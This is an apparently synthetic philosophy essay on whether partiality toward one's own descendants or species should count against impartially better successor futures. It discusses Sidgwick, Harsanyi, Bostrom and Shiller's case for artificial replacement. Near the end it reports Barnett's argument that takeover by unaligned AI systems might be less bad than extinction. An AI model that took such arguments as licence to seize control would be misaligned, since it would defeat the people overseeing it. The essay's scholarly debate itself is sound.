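# Whether a preference for one's own group and home should count in shaping the long-run future

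## The question and the concepts it needs

Moral philosophers have long asked how far a person may put family, friends and compatriots ahead of strangers. The same question arises about the long-run future, whose inhabitants may descend from people now alive or may have no connection with them. Some writers hold that only the quality of that future matters, while others hold that humans may, or should, want their own descendants, culture or home to carry on, even if that reduces the total good.

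Suppose a fixed stock of resources can support one of two futures. In the Home future, 10 billion descendants of people now alive each have a welfare of 50, where welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The total is 500 billion. In the Successor future, 20 billion beings unrelated to anyone now alive each have a welfare of 60, for a total of 1,200 billion. Assume that a unit of welfare means the same for both kinds of being, and that people now alive fare equally well in either future.

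One side of the dispute considers only how many beings there will be and how well they will live. It ranks outcomes by impartial aggregation, which combines everyone's welfare with equal weight. The Successor future ranks higher, with 2.4 times the total welfare, and it would also rank higher on average welfare. The other side also considers who these beings are and what relation they have to the people making the choice. Its members can accept every number above and still choose Home, because they accept some form of partiality, which means giving extra weight to some beings because of their relation to oneself. The form at issue here is group preference, the preference that one's own kind, descendants, culture or home continue and do well, for reasons beyond what their welfare adds to the total.

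A partial or an impartial chooser could pick either future. A partial chooser might reject Home because choosing it means giving up 700 billion units, and an impartial chooser would switch to Home if its total were larger. Successionism, the view that humanity should accept or seek replacement by a more valuable successor, is a more specific position than impartiality.

### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

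Philosophers usually state the disagreement in terms of reasons for action. Thomas Nagel explained the distinction they rely on in his 1979 lectures, available from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), using terms he took from Derek Parfit. On Nagel's account, any reason a person has takes a general form that applies to anyone in comparable circumstances. The reason is agent-neutral if this form makes no essential reference to the person who has the reason. Nagel imagines a hospital patient with severe burns who hears the man in the next bed groaning. The patient has a reason to want his neighbour to get a painkiller because his neighbour's pain is awful, and anyone else who knows about the pain has the same reason.

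An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of phoning a friend to make her happy. If all that counts is that the call will make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, because the caller would have had just as much reason to cheer up a stranger. But it may also count that she is the caller's friend. The principle is then "if an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to do it", where *p* is whoever is acting. The reason is agent-relative because *p* appears in the "if" clause. Parfit applied the same distinction to whole moral theories. Agent-neutral theories, such as utilitarianism, give everyone common aims, while agent-relative theories, such as egoism, give different people different aims.

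Being agent-relative does not make a reason less general. Nagel points out that if something is in Jones's interest and against Smith's, Jones has reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason to want it not to happen.

A defender of the Home future could be appealing to either kind of reason. "Everyone has reason to promote the survival of humanity" is agent-neutral in form, because it names humanity without referring back to the agent. It would give an intelligent alien as much reason to side with humans as a human has. "Everyone has reason to promote the survival of their own species" gives the human and the alien different aims. Defending the first claim requires explaining what is special about humans, while defending the second requires explaining what is special about a species being one's own.

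Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is the right tool. Korsgaard argues that values are intersubjective, rather than subjective or objective, and depend on the structure of personal relations. If she is right, the answer would depend heavily on what relations living people can have with descendants who do not yet exist.

### Global values and personal preferences

People who favour one of the futures may also be making claims of very different strength. A global value is a judgement about which outcome is better for the world, and it is meant to hold for anyone who judges. A personal preference is what a person wants, without claiming that others ought to want it too. David Hume noticed this difference in ordinary speech. A man who calls someone his enemy speaks from his own situation, but a man who calls someone depraved expects his whole audience to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia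 of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) illustrates Hume's point with Rasputin. I may agree that Rasputin is your enemy without concluding that he is mine, but if I agree that he is depraved, I make that judgement too.

Someone who says "Home is the better outcome" is making a claim of the second sort and must be prepared to tell the 20 billion successors that they should agree, whereas someone who says only "I want Home" need not. Nina Panickssery makes the more modest claim in her 2025 essay *why i am not a successionist*, which opposes replacing humanity with AI. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological humans. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, which she compares to preferring her family to yours, and she writes that it would be weird to say you should prefer her family too.

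A personal preference differs from an agent-relative reason, although both refer to the person who has them. "I want my descendants to flourish" reports a desire, while "Anyone has reason to favour their own descendants" is a claim about everybody and may be false. The desire may or may not give its owner a reason that other people can recognise. Nagel thinks that some desires do. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), he holds that others can see why someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has reason to try, without thinking that her reaching the summit is objectively valuable or gives them any reason to help. He does not call people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping irrational, but he says that he can understand their reasons only from within a system of values alien to him. He also warns against mistaking one's own tastes for "cosmic values".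 Much of the dispute over Home concerns whether a group preference is more like the climber's project, the runner's taste, or the burned man's claim to a painkiller.

Impartial aggregation of welfare is neutral about who benefits, but it still involves value judgements. Impartiality alone requires very little. Bernard Gert defines it as acting, in a given respect, without being influenced by which members of a group benefit or suffer. By that standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a murderer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be perfectly impartial about their religion and occupation. Impartial aggregation adds that each being's good matters equally and that the goods of different beings sum to a total that ranks outcomes. Those who apply it to decisions usually add that one should bring about the highest-ranked outcome.

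Each of these steps has opponents who accept the one before it. John Taurek accepted that everyone deserves equal respect but denied that the goods of separate people add up to an overall good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a lifeguard who can save either one drowning person or five others. On Taurek's view, the lifeguard would show equal respect by flipping a coin, because that gives everyone the same chance. Nagel agrees with Henry Sidgwick that everyone's good is equally important from "the point of view of the Universe", but he questions whether that viewpoint should dominate people's decisions. In the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he says the essence of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, is the idea that the only real values are agent-neutral. These objections don't show that impartial aggregation is mistaken,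 but its supporters need to argue for it, just as the supporters of Home do for their view.

### What "one's own" can mean

So far "one's own" has stood for several things. It may mean people now alive, rather than anyone who comes later. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, defends giving less weight to people in the very distant future than to contemporaries, even complete strangers. It may mean descendants, whatever they turn out to be like. It may mean the human species, which Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, puts at the end of a list of special ties running from children and parents through friends and compatriots. Or it may mean a culture and its values, whoever carries them on, or a place, such as a homeland or the Earth.

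In ordinary life these tend to go together, since a person's grandchildren are usually human, grow up with some of the family's customs, and live on the same planet. Over long periods they can separate. Riedener suggests that far-future descendants may have evolved into cyborgs or AI entirely, with friendships and pleasures that people today could not recognise. He also imagines that half of humanity descends from perfectly human-like aliens who arrived on Earth long ago, so neighbours who seem alike in every way might share no ancestors. In Panickssery's example, only the place stays the same. Chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet.

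The table sorts some cases of this kind from the standpoint of someone living today. The third case keeps the human-like aliens on their own planet, and the fourth is an addition.

| Who benefits | Now alive | Descendants | Same species | Same culture or values | Same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger on another continent today, with an unfamiliar way of life | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only if "place" means the Earth |
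| Descendants who have become machines in remote space and kept none of our customs | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Future human-like aliens on their own planet | No | No | In everything but ancestry | No | No |
| Machines elsewhere that keep up human languages, law and music | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Another Earth species that replaces humans and starts afresh | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The description of the Home future specifies only that its inhabitants are descendants. They might have left the Earth and forgotten everything their ancestors cared about, while the beings in the Successor future lived on Earth and still read Homer. Someone loyal to a culture would then have both a partial and an impartial reason to choose Successor. If only the welfare of people now alive matters, the two futures are equally good, because those people fare equally well in both. Someone who cares about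 those people's wishes for what comes after them would still have a basis for comparing the futures.

### Permitted, required and better

Three claims about Home are easy to confuse. The first is that people now alive may choose it, meaning that doing so would not be wrong. The second is that they must choose it, so choosing Successor would be wrong. The third is that Home is the better outcome, which is a claim about global value.

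Someone can defend choosing Home as permissible while conceding that Successor is better by impartial standards. Lange defines the relevant permissions, which philosophers call options, as permissions to bring about an outcome because it serves one's own interests or those of one's intimates, even though another outcome would be impartially better. For example, a person might be allowed to give an old friend two units of happiness when the same effort would have given a stranger five. The permission also leaves the other choice open, so giving the stranger the five units would not be wrong either.

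Requirements are stronger and come from associative duties, which people owe to others because of a special relationship. If someone has time to help only their sister or a stranger, such a duty may require them to help the sister even though the stranger's need is more urgent. Someone who fails in this duty wrongs the sister. But the duty does not imply that the world is better if she gets the help, or that her interests are objectively worth more.

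Lange distinguishes four positions, according to whether one accepts permissions to be partial, requirements to be partial, both or neither. Accepting both is closest to common sense. He credits Shelly Kagan with the most forceful defence of accepting neither. On that view, choosing Home would be wrong once it was clear that Successor was impartially better. Someone who accepts permissions can agree that Successor is better but deny that choosing Home is wrong. A person could also believe that Home is the better outcome and still think that no one has a duty to bring it about, unless they also believe that people must always do what is best.

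Friends and sisters already exist, but the inhabitants of the two futures do not. Population ethics deals with comparing outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Home and Successor differ in both respects. If the Successor future held only 10 billion beings at 60 each, its total would exceed Home's by 100 billion; the other 600 billion of the gap comes from the second 10 billion lives. Whether extra lives make an outcome better in this way is controversial. Riedener notes that some critics of the usual argument for prioritizing the far future reject its assumption that there are strong reasons to bring people into existence. Even comparing 50 with 60 is a problem for person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, because nobody who would live at 50 in one future would live at 60 in the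 other.

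## The case for counting everyone's good equally

People who defend adding up everyone's good impartially often start from *Methods of Ethics* (1874), by the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick begins with a single life. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods of many separate moments, and he finds it self-evident that a moment does not matter more just because it comes sooner. A prudent person may still prefer a present good because it is more certain.

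Sidgwick then constructs universal good in the same way, with the goods of all sentient individuals as its parts. No individual's good is more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case. He adds that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not just at some part of it. From these two intuitions he derives a maxim of benevolence: each of us must give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, except where it is smaller, or where we are less sure of knowing or achieving it. Universal good in this sense includes the good of both the 10 billion descendants in the Home future and the 20 billion unrelated beings in the Successor future.

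Sidgwick also accepts a weaker principle of fairness. The mere fact that A and B are different individuals can't make it right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A. A supporter of Home can agree to this, since humans who favour humans can allow aliens to favour aliens. Sidgwick says that the principle does little more than put the burden of proof on people who treat others in ways they would complain about if others did the same to them. The case against Home therefore depends on benevolence.

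Sidgwick thought earlier utilitarians had left a gap here. John Stuart Mill had argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick objected that desires for different parts of the general happiness do not add up to a desire for the whole. Some people may want a human future, and some successors may want their own, without anyone wanting the largest total. Sidgwick thought only the intuition of benevolence could fill the gap.

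The principle extends beyond humans and beyond the present. Sidgwick calls it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out any pleasure of any sentient being. In a passage that appears on Quotewise, he also held that when someone lives cannot change the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, although our effects on posterity are less certain.

### Whether evolution discredits partiality

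Rational egoism, the view that it is rational for a person to pursue only her own good, also seemed self-evident. Sidgwick found it just as rational as benevolence and despaired of choosing between them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to settle the matter in favour of impartiality by asking where the two beliefs came from. Natural selection would favour creatures that cared about themselves, their kin and those they cooperate with, whether or not this care reflected any moral truth. Equal concern for strangers usually reduces reproductive success, so selection does not explain why anyone believes in universal benevolence. They infer that people more probably arrive at this belief by reasoning.

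This argument threatens loyalty to kin as much as it threatens selfishness. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) recall the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's quip that he would not lay down his life for one brother but would do it for two brothers or eight cousins. Full brothers share half their genes on average and first cousins an eighth, so either group would together carry as many of his genes as he does. Brad Hooker offered the counterexample that people think one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one, even though this does nothing for one's genes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that benevolence already recommends the larger benefit, so Hooker would need a case in which the old relative should come before a stranger who would gain even more. They suspect that people absorbed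 the principle of putting the relative first in such cases from parents and elders whose interests it serves.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with the 2012 paper, answers that one can also claim that kin loyalty is self-evident. Sidgwick denied that we self-evidently owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally, and Crisp suspects that the vast majority of people would reject this denial. He adds that an evolutionary origin does not by itself discredit a belief, since the ability to see that 7 + 5 = 12 presumably evolved too. Singer and de Lazari-Radek had already replied to the comparison with arithmetic by arguing that a false moral belief might have helped our ancestors survive, whereas bad arithmetic would not have.

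Crisp has nevertheless moved some way towards impartiality. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants will sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give up their own good for others and put no weight on who benefits. The rationality of the first group seems to him more doubtful. Unlike the evolutionary argument, this gives impartialists a direct reason to think that the amount of good is a firmer basis for choice than who receives it. But Crisp also thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement when their equals disagree with them, as they do here.

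Kahane (2014) raises a more damaging objection in *Evolution and Impartiality*. If an evolutionary origin undermines a belief, the belief that pain is bad should be among the first undermined, because an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. Benevolence requires treating everyone's good alike but does not specify what that good is, so it gives no guidance without some justified belief about welfare. Kahane argues that if the belief that pain is bad can be rescued, the case against partiality fails. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their own argument persuasive but not decisive, and it seems no stronger than that.

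The argument also fits a preference for humanity poorly. On its account, evolution should produce concern within groups of up to about 200 individuals, and none for outsiders with whom there is no prospect of cooperation. Wanting there to be humans in a million years goes far beyond that. Perhaps concern for family has extended to humanity, but that extension needs explaining, and impartialists have a view about where it should end. In 1981 Singer described moral progress as an expanding circle of altruism, which grows from family and tribe to nation and race, then to all humans, and then to animals. Sidgwick had recorded a common opinion that we owe more to neighbours and fellow-countrymen than to others, and perhaps more to people of our own race. Few moral philosophers would now defend favouring one's own race, and an impartialist can ask why favouring one's own species is any more defensible.

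### Anonymity

Economists and philosophers state the impartial part of Sidgwick's principle as a condition called anonymity. Take a population of n people and write an outcome as a list of their welfare levels, w = (w(1), w(2), …, w(n)), where w(i) is the welfare of person i. A permutation π reshuffles the names. Anonymity says that for every list and every permutation,

(w(1), w(2), …, w(n)) is exactly as good as (w(π(1)), w(π(2)), …, w(π(n))).

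Under anonymity, if Ada's well-being is 10 and Ben's is 90, the outcome would be just as good with their levels swapped. Ranking outcomes by total well-being satisfies this condition, but so does ranking them by the well-being of the worst-off person. The total ranks an outcome with levels of 10 and 90 above one with 40 and 50, while the worst-off person's level gives the opposite ranking.

Home and Successor have different inhabitants, so comparing them requires a wider version of the condition. On this version, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each welfare level, even if nobody lives in both. An impartialist can then compare Home with Successor without adding up the welfare in each.

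1. Home, with 10 billion descendants at 50, is as good as a future with 10 billion unrelated beings at 50. This follows from the wider anonymity condition.
2. A future in which those same unrelated beings have 60 each is better, because it is better for all of them and worse for nobody.
3. Adding another 10 billion beings at 60 makes the future better still, and the result is Successor.

Someone with a group preference will refuse the first step, which swaps descendants for strangers. Many defenders of person-affecting views will also refuse it, though not out of loyalty to descendants. People who see no value in extra happy lives can accept the swap and the improvement and reject only the addition, but they would still have to rank a smaller Successor future, with 10 billion beings at 60, above Home.

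### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Anonymity does not determine how to combine people's welfare. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi published two arguments for adding it up.

He first asked what someone would choose who did not know which person she would be. She must compare two policies for a society of n people, and she has an equal chance, 1/n, of ending up as each of them, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Harsanyi assumes that she chooses rationally under risk. In the standard theory this means maximising expected utility, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. He also assumes that she values being a given person exactly as highly as that person's life is good for them. The value of a policy to her is then

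(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

where u₁ is the first person's welfare under the policy, and so on. This is average welfare, and while the number of people stays fixed, ranking by the average and ranking by the total come to the same thing. If one policy gives three people 90, 30 and 30 and another gives each of them 45, she prefers the unequal one, with an average of 50. Harsanyi called the preferences people form in this way ethical and kept them apart from their subjective preferences, which may be as partial as they like.

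Critics have attacked both assumptions about the observer. John Rawls thought that people choosing without knowing their own position would protect themselves against the worst position rather than gamble on equal chances. Amartya Sen questioned whether the numbers that describe someone's choices under risk also measure how well her life goes. If they do not, the formula adds up something other than welfare.

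The most important assumption here is that the observer has an equal chance of becoming anyone. If the observer were 2.4 times as likely to become any given descendant as any given stranger, the same reasoning would give each descendant 2.4 times the weight of each stranger. Harsanyi assumed equal probabilities as a way of modelling impartiality, and the equal weights follow from that assumption. The thought experiment may make impartiality vivid to people who already accept it, but a supporter of Home can refuse to choose as though she might turn out to be anyone.

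The comparison also depends on who "anyone" includes when the two futures have different inhabitants. If the observer is sure to exist in whichever future she picks, she compares an average of 50 in Home with 60 in Successor. If she might be any of the 30 billion possible inhabitants of the two futures, and never existing counts as zero, Home is worth 500/30, or about 16.7, and Successor 1,200/30, or 40, which restores the ratio of 2.4 between the totals. If she could only be one of the 10 billion possible descendants, Home is worth 50 to her and Successor is worth zero.

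### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument, from 1955, drops the imaginary observer. It concerns a fixed population of n people and prospects, meaning outcomes or lotteries over outcomes. The theorem has three assumptions:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person follows expected utility theory, so some function uᵢ represents it.
- The overall ranking, from the standpoint of society, also follows expected utility theory, so some function W represents it.
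- If two prospects are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

From these Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must be a weighted sum of individual welfare:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Pareto indifference means that two prospects with the same list of individual utilities must rank equally, so W can depend only on that list. Expected utility theory means that a lottery's value, both for each person and in W, is the probability-weighted average of the values of its results. The value of a fifty-fifty lottery, for example, is exactly halfway between the values of its two results. A function of the list that respects all such mixtures has to be linear, so it multiplies each person's utility by a constant weight, adds the products, and perhaps adds a further constant b. If we also assume that a prospect is better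 whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one, everyone's weight can be positive.

Harsanyi's assumptions do not require the weights to be equal. Suppose Dana and Sol will both exist whatever happens, and only Dana is a descendant of people now alive. A chooser can rank prospects by W = 2.4 × Dana's utility + Sol's utility and still satisfy every assumption. This function treats lotteries as expected utility theory requires, ranks two prospects equally whenever they are equally good for both people, and rises when either of them gains and neither loses.

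To rule out giving Dana's welfare more weight than Sol's, an impartialist has to add anonymity. Giving Dana 10 and Sol nothing makes the weighted total, W, equal to 24, while giving Sol 10 and Dana nothing makes it 10. Under anonymity, these outcomes are equally good because they differ only in who gets the 10, so the weights must be the same. Anonymity also requires a common unit of welfare for the two people. The theorem does not supply one, since doubling every number on Dana's scale and halving her weight leaves the overall ranking unchanged.

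Harsanyi's theorem does conflict with some forms of group preference. Suppose two prospects give everyone the same welfare, but human music survives in only one. Pareto indifference requires us to rank them equally. Within Harsanyi's framework, a person can give extra weight to the welfare of descendants, but she can't value the survival of a culture, a species or a home for its own sake. Someone who does value it will reject Pareto indifference, and the proof gives her no independent reason to accept it.

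Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the framework also leaves out fairness. On that framework, if giving a drug to Dana is as good as giving it to Sol, tossing a coin is no better than simply giving it to Dana. People who share Taurek's view of the lifeguard will find that hard to accept. The theorem also assumes the same population in every prospect, so it does not apply directly to Home and Successor.

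### How scale enters

If everyone's good counts equally, the size of the future matters a great deal. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) reports estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future for the better is a key moral priority. If humanity stays on Earth, they expect about 10¹⁴ future people, or 10,000 for every person now alive. If they allow even a small probability that humanity will settle other star systems or that there will be digital sentient beings, the expected number rises to between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴⁵.

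Nick Bostrom made a calculation of this kind in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Together, these figures give 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each lives for a century, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom also gave a more cautious figure of 10²³ biological humans at a time, assuming 10¹⁰ around each star.

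Delay still matters far less than survival on this reckoning. If a settled future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of it. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should prioritize reducing extinction risk over speeding up progress. By the same arithmetic, even a tiny probability can matter if enough people are affected. In Riedener's example, a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10²⁴ people amounts to 10¹⁵ people in expectation.

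Scale alone does not favour Successor over Home. In Home, our descendants could settle the galaxies too, and if they were as numerous and lived as well as the inhabitants of Successor, an impartialist would be indifferent between the two futures. But scale magnifies any difference that remains. Suppose that Home contains only biological humans and Successor only digital minds, with equal welfare per life. On Bostrom's figures, Successor is then 10¹⁵ times as large, so to prefer Home, someone would have to give each of its inhabitants more than 10¹⁵ times as much weight. The gap may disappear if they count digital descendants as their own, so the comparison depends heavily on who belongs to the group.

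Schmidt and Barrett advise readers to treat such estimates "with a heavy grain of salt". They cite the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks the annual risk of extinction is high enough that we should mainly consider the next few thousand years. Giving future people less weight for this reason is compatible with impartiality, because the discount depends on how likely they are to exist, not on who they are.

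The large totals also depend on the assumption that additional happy lives make the world better. MacAskill says that if people will be sufficiently well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, denies this. He imagines a wand that could create trillions of happy beings in a region of space so remote that nobody could ever reach or contact them. On MacAskill's view, leaving the wand unused would seem extraordinarily bad, but Bramble sees nothing bad in it. If he is right, Successor's larger population is not a reason to prefer it.

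### Room for partiality

Impartialists do not usually want people to treat their children like strangers. Sidgwick took Jeremy Bentham's formula "every man to count for one, nobody for more than one" to describe the goal, not the rules by which people will best reach it. The *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe* reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer make the same distinction in their 2014 book. The right test of an act may be whether it has the best consequences, but people may decide best by following some fairly simple rules.

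Sidgwick gives several reasons why, even if everyone's good counts equally, the world goes better when people mostly look after those near them. They understand the needs of people they love, and they work harder for them. Affection is among the most intense pleasures, and people tend to return it. Most of us lack the power or knowledge to do much good for more than a few others. Families and friends also come to expect help, and it hurts them not to get it. Children need years of protection and training, and people commonly thought the family was the best way to provide it. Sidgwick thinks that without such attachments, most people would feel only what Aristotle called "a watery kindness" towards others. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objects that people's deepest commitments belong to their own perspective and lose something essential when a theory translates them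 into units of universal good.

These reasons do not apply well to the distant future. Nobody today knows what people will need a million years from now, whether or not those people are our descendants. They cannot return our affection, and descendants who never exist will not be disappointed that we failed them. If our limited power is a reason for each generation to look after its own children, the inhabitants of Successor could do that as well as those of Home.

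People now alive might enjoy the thought of having descendants, and impartial aggregation would count that pleasure. But Successor's total is 700 billion units higher. To make up the difference, each of the roughly 8 billion people alive today would have to gain 87.5 units from the thought, more than the 50 units in a whole life in Home.

Motivation may be the exception. If people will work to prevent extinction for the sake of their descendants but not for strangers, an impartialist has good reason to encourage their attachment to a human future. That reason holds only while the attachment leads people to do more good, so it no longer applies when they face a clear choice between Home and a better Successor. Sidgwick accepted that all his reasons for partiality were conditional in this way.

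Some impartialists go further and allow partiality to count in its own right. As Bramble reports, MacAskill accepts special reasons of partiality and reciprocity, which give extra weight to the interests of people alive today, and Toby Ord, another longtermist philosopher, says we may have special duties to family and members of our own community. MacAskill also accepts moral limits on what people may do for a good end, so he would not let anyone violate the rights of living people to bring Successor about.

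His allowance makes no difference in the original example, where people now alive fare equally well in both futures. It can matter if Successor leaves them worse off. Suppose each of the 8 billion people now alive would lose 50 units under Successor, or 400 billion in total. That loss would outweigh Successor's lead of 700 billion if their interests received more than 1.75 times the normal weight. With 10¹⁴ people in each future, still at 50 and 60 units each, the lead would grow to 10¹⁵, and their interests would need more than 2,500 times the normal weight.

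Extending the allowance for partiality from people now alive to distant descendants would need a separate argument. Reciprocity does not provide one, since people a million years from now have done nothing for us. Riedener makes a similar point about gratitude, compensation and friendship, which generally tie us more closely to our contemporaries than to people in the far future. Partiality might extend further if descent itself creates a special relationship, but MacAskill can allow partiality toward the living without accepting that.

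## The case for giving way to better successors

A person can rank Successor above Home without thinking that humans should bring Successor about. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that they should. According to his Artificial Replacement Thesis, once humans can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humans should engineer their own extinction and spend the resources on those creatures.

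Shiller imagines humans dying out without killing. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says that his argument does not justify forcing extinction on people who object. He also leaves open whether replacement is a duty, because people may have a right to go on having human children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do as a species.

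### Shiller's premises

Written out in full, his argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, unfulfillable desires and cruelty. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and a designer need not copy them.
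3. Land, energy and raw materials would do more good if they supported artificial creatures instead of humans.
4. The change need not cost people now alive very much.
5. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

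Shiller defends the last premise by comparing it with a principle about harm. Most people agree that it would be wrong to keep heating the climate for our own economic gain, even if the people who suffer from it will owe their existence to that choice. He sees no good way to accept this and reject a similar reason to benefit the future. The distinction between lowering people's welfare and failing to raise it doesn't justify treating the two differently, because a choice that determines who will exist doesn't lower or raise any particular future person's welfare. It only selects between different populations with different levels of welfare. Shiller adds that most large policies will have some bad effects in the far future, so if only harms counted, we might have to reject policies that do much more good than harm.

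In the climate example, the people who live later are human descendants whichever policy we choose, so the example leaves out the issue that divides Home from Successor. A supporter of Home can accept the Future Beneficence Principle for human generations and deny that it covers artificial ones. Shiller's conclusion requires that an artificial creature's welfare count as much as a human's, whatever its relation to us. This is the wider anonymity condition from the previous section. He mostly takes it for granted, writing that it is morally irrelevant that the creatures are made of silicon.

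As with Home and Successor, he needs to add up welfare only where greater efficiency means more creatures, and he avoids committing to any theory of why we should benefit future generations.

Shiller also has an argument that a partial person might accept. Under Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends this principle to the choice between human and artificial offspring, and concludes that we should choose "that our children be artificial, rather than natural". A mother who follows Savulescu's principle need not be impartial, since she is choosing among her own possible children. But the extension applies to her only if making a creature is enough to make it her child, a question an impartialist doesn't have to settle.

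Group preference also gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. Shiller thinks the last humans need not feel anguish or loneliness. But someone who wants there to be humans in a thousand years would consider their absence bad in itself, however pleasant the last generation's lives were. Shiller calls our attachment to our own species understandable, but he doubts that it has a weighty justification, and he compares it to biases in favour of one's own sex, subculture or race. He does not argue against agent-relative reasons as such. He names three natural grounds for sceptics to disagree: artificial minds may be impossible or impossible to recognise, humans may have some value that nothing could replace, or we may owe little to future generations. Sceptics could also disagree simply because they are partial to humans.

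His replies to objections also fail to address people who want humans to continue because humans are their own kind, though the replies are reasonable answers to people who think human lives contain something special. To people who would rather improve humans, he answers that starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. To those who think hardship gives life depth, he answers that designers could include whatever hardships are good for a creature, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount by luck. To those who value diversity, he answers that artificial creatures could vary more than humans do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

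Shiller thinks it about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much and artificial creatures could make better use of the resources. Many readers will take that as evidence against his premises. He allows for this, saying that the paper can be read as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its premises by showing what follows from them.

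### Handfield on the last generations

Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, gives a fuller account of what extinction would cost the people who live through it. He builds on James Lenman and Samuel Scheffler, who observe that much of what people work for needs later generations to carry it on. Handfield divides the welfare of generation i into two parts:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n),

where n is the number of generations there will ever be. The private goods pᵢ are those that the generation produces and enjoys itself. The shared goods sᵢ(n) come from later generations who continue its projects, so they depend on how many generations follow and on what those generations do.

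Suppose the present generation, which may be the last, has private goods of 40, and would gain another 10 in shared goods if one more generation continued its work. But resources are running out, and the next generation's private goods would be −30. By having children, the present generation would raise its own welfare from 40 to 50 and create people at −30. Those people could raise their welfare to −20 by having children of their own, who would be just as badly off.

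Handfield calls reasons of this kind partial because they depend on a generation's relationship to those who come after it. He grants that a benevolent impartial observer would also want the generation's projects to succeed. But the species cannot last forever, so some generation's projects must be cut short, and from an impartial standpoint it makes no obvious difference which generation that is. His impartial case for ending the species relies on the modest claim that it is better for a population not to exist if everyone in it falls below a sufficiently low level of well-being. The last generations could therefore have both strong partial reasons to continue the species and an impartial duty to end it.

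Handfield thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity survives long enough. Ten or twenty bad generations would not be enough to create it, because later ones might flourish. But in about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, other solar systems will eventually become uninhabitable, and the universe will run short of usable energy. If creating people with wretched lives counts as harming them, he says, a constraint against harming innocent people for one's own benefit could make extinction compulsory. He expects people in that position to have trouble recognizing that the time has come, because their attachments will incline them to continue.

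Handfield's case gives Shiller's argument only limited support, because a person can accept a duty to stop having children in Handfield's case and reject it in Shiller's. Handfield's last humans should stop because their children would have terrible lives, while Shiller's should stop even though their children would have decent lives, because something else could live better on the same resources.

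Handfield's model does help with the fourth premise, though. Successors could have very high private goods and supply no shared goods to us. Handfield says that if an unrelated alien species happened to produce the cultural achievements we hope for from our descendants, this would add nothing to our well-being. Shared goods depend on cultural continuity, and he does not think the people who provide it have to belong to our species. So how much the last humans would lose by being replaced depends heavily on whether the artificial creatures would take up human projects or start afresh.

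### Asteroids and AI takeovers

Shiller considers a deliberate choice, while Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) applies impartial standards to a future that people might get without choosing it, in which AI systems that do not share human preferences take control.

Barnett criticises how many longtermists use Bostrom's argument for putting survival ahead of faster progress. Those who worry about AI infer that advanced AI is worth delaying, perhaps for a long time, if this lowers the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Barnett objects that a giant asteroid would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AIs that replaced humans would probably build one and spread it through space. He thinks longtermists have confused the risk that no civilisation will exist in the future with the risk that another form of life will replace humans.

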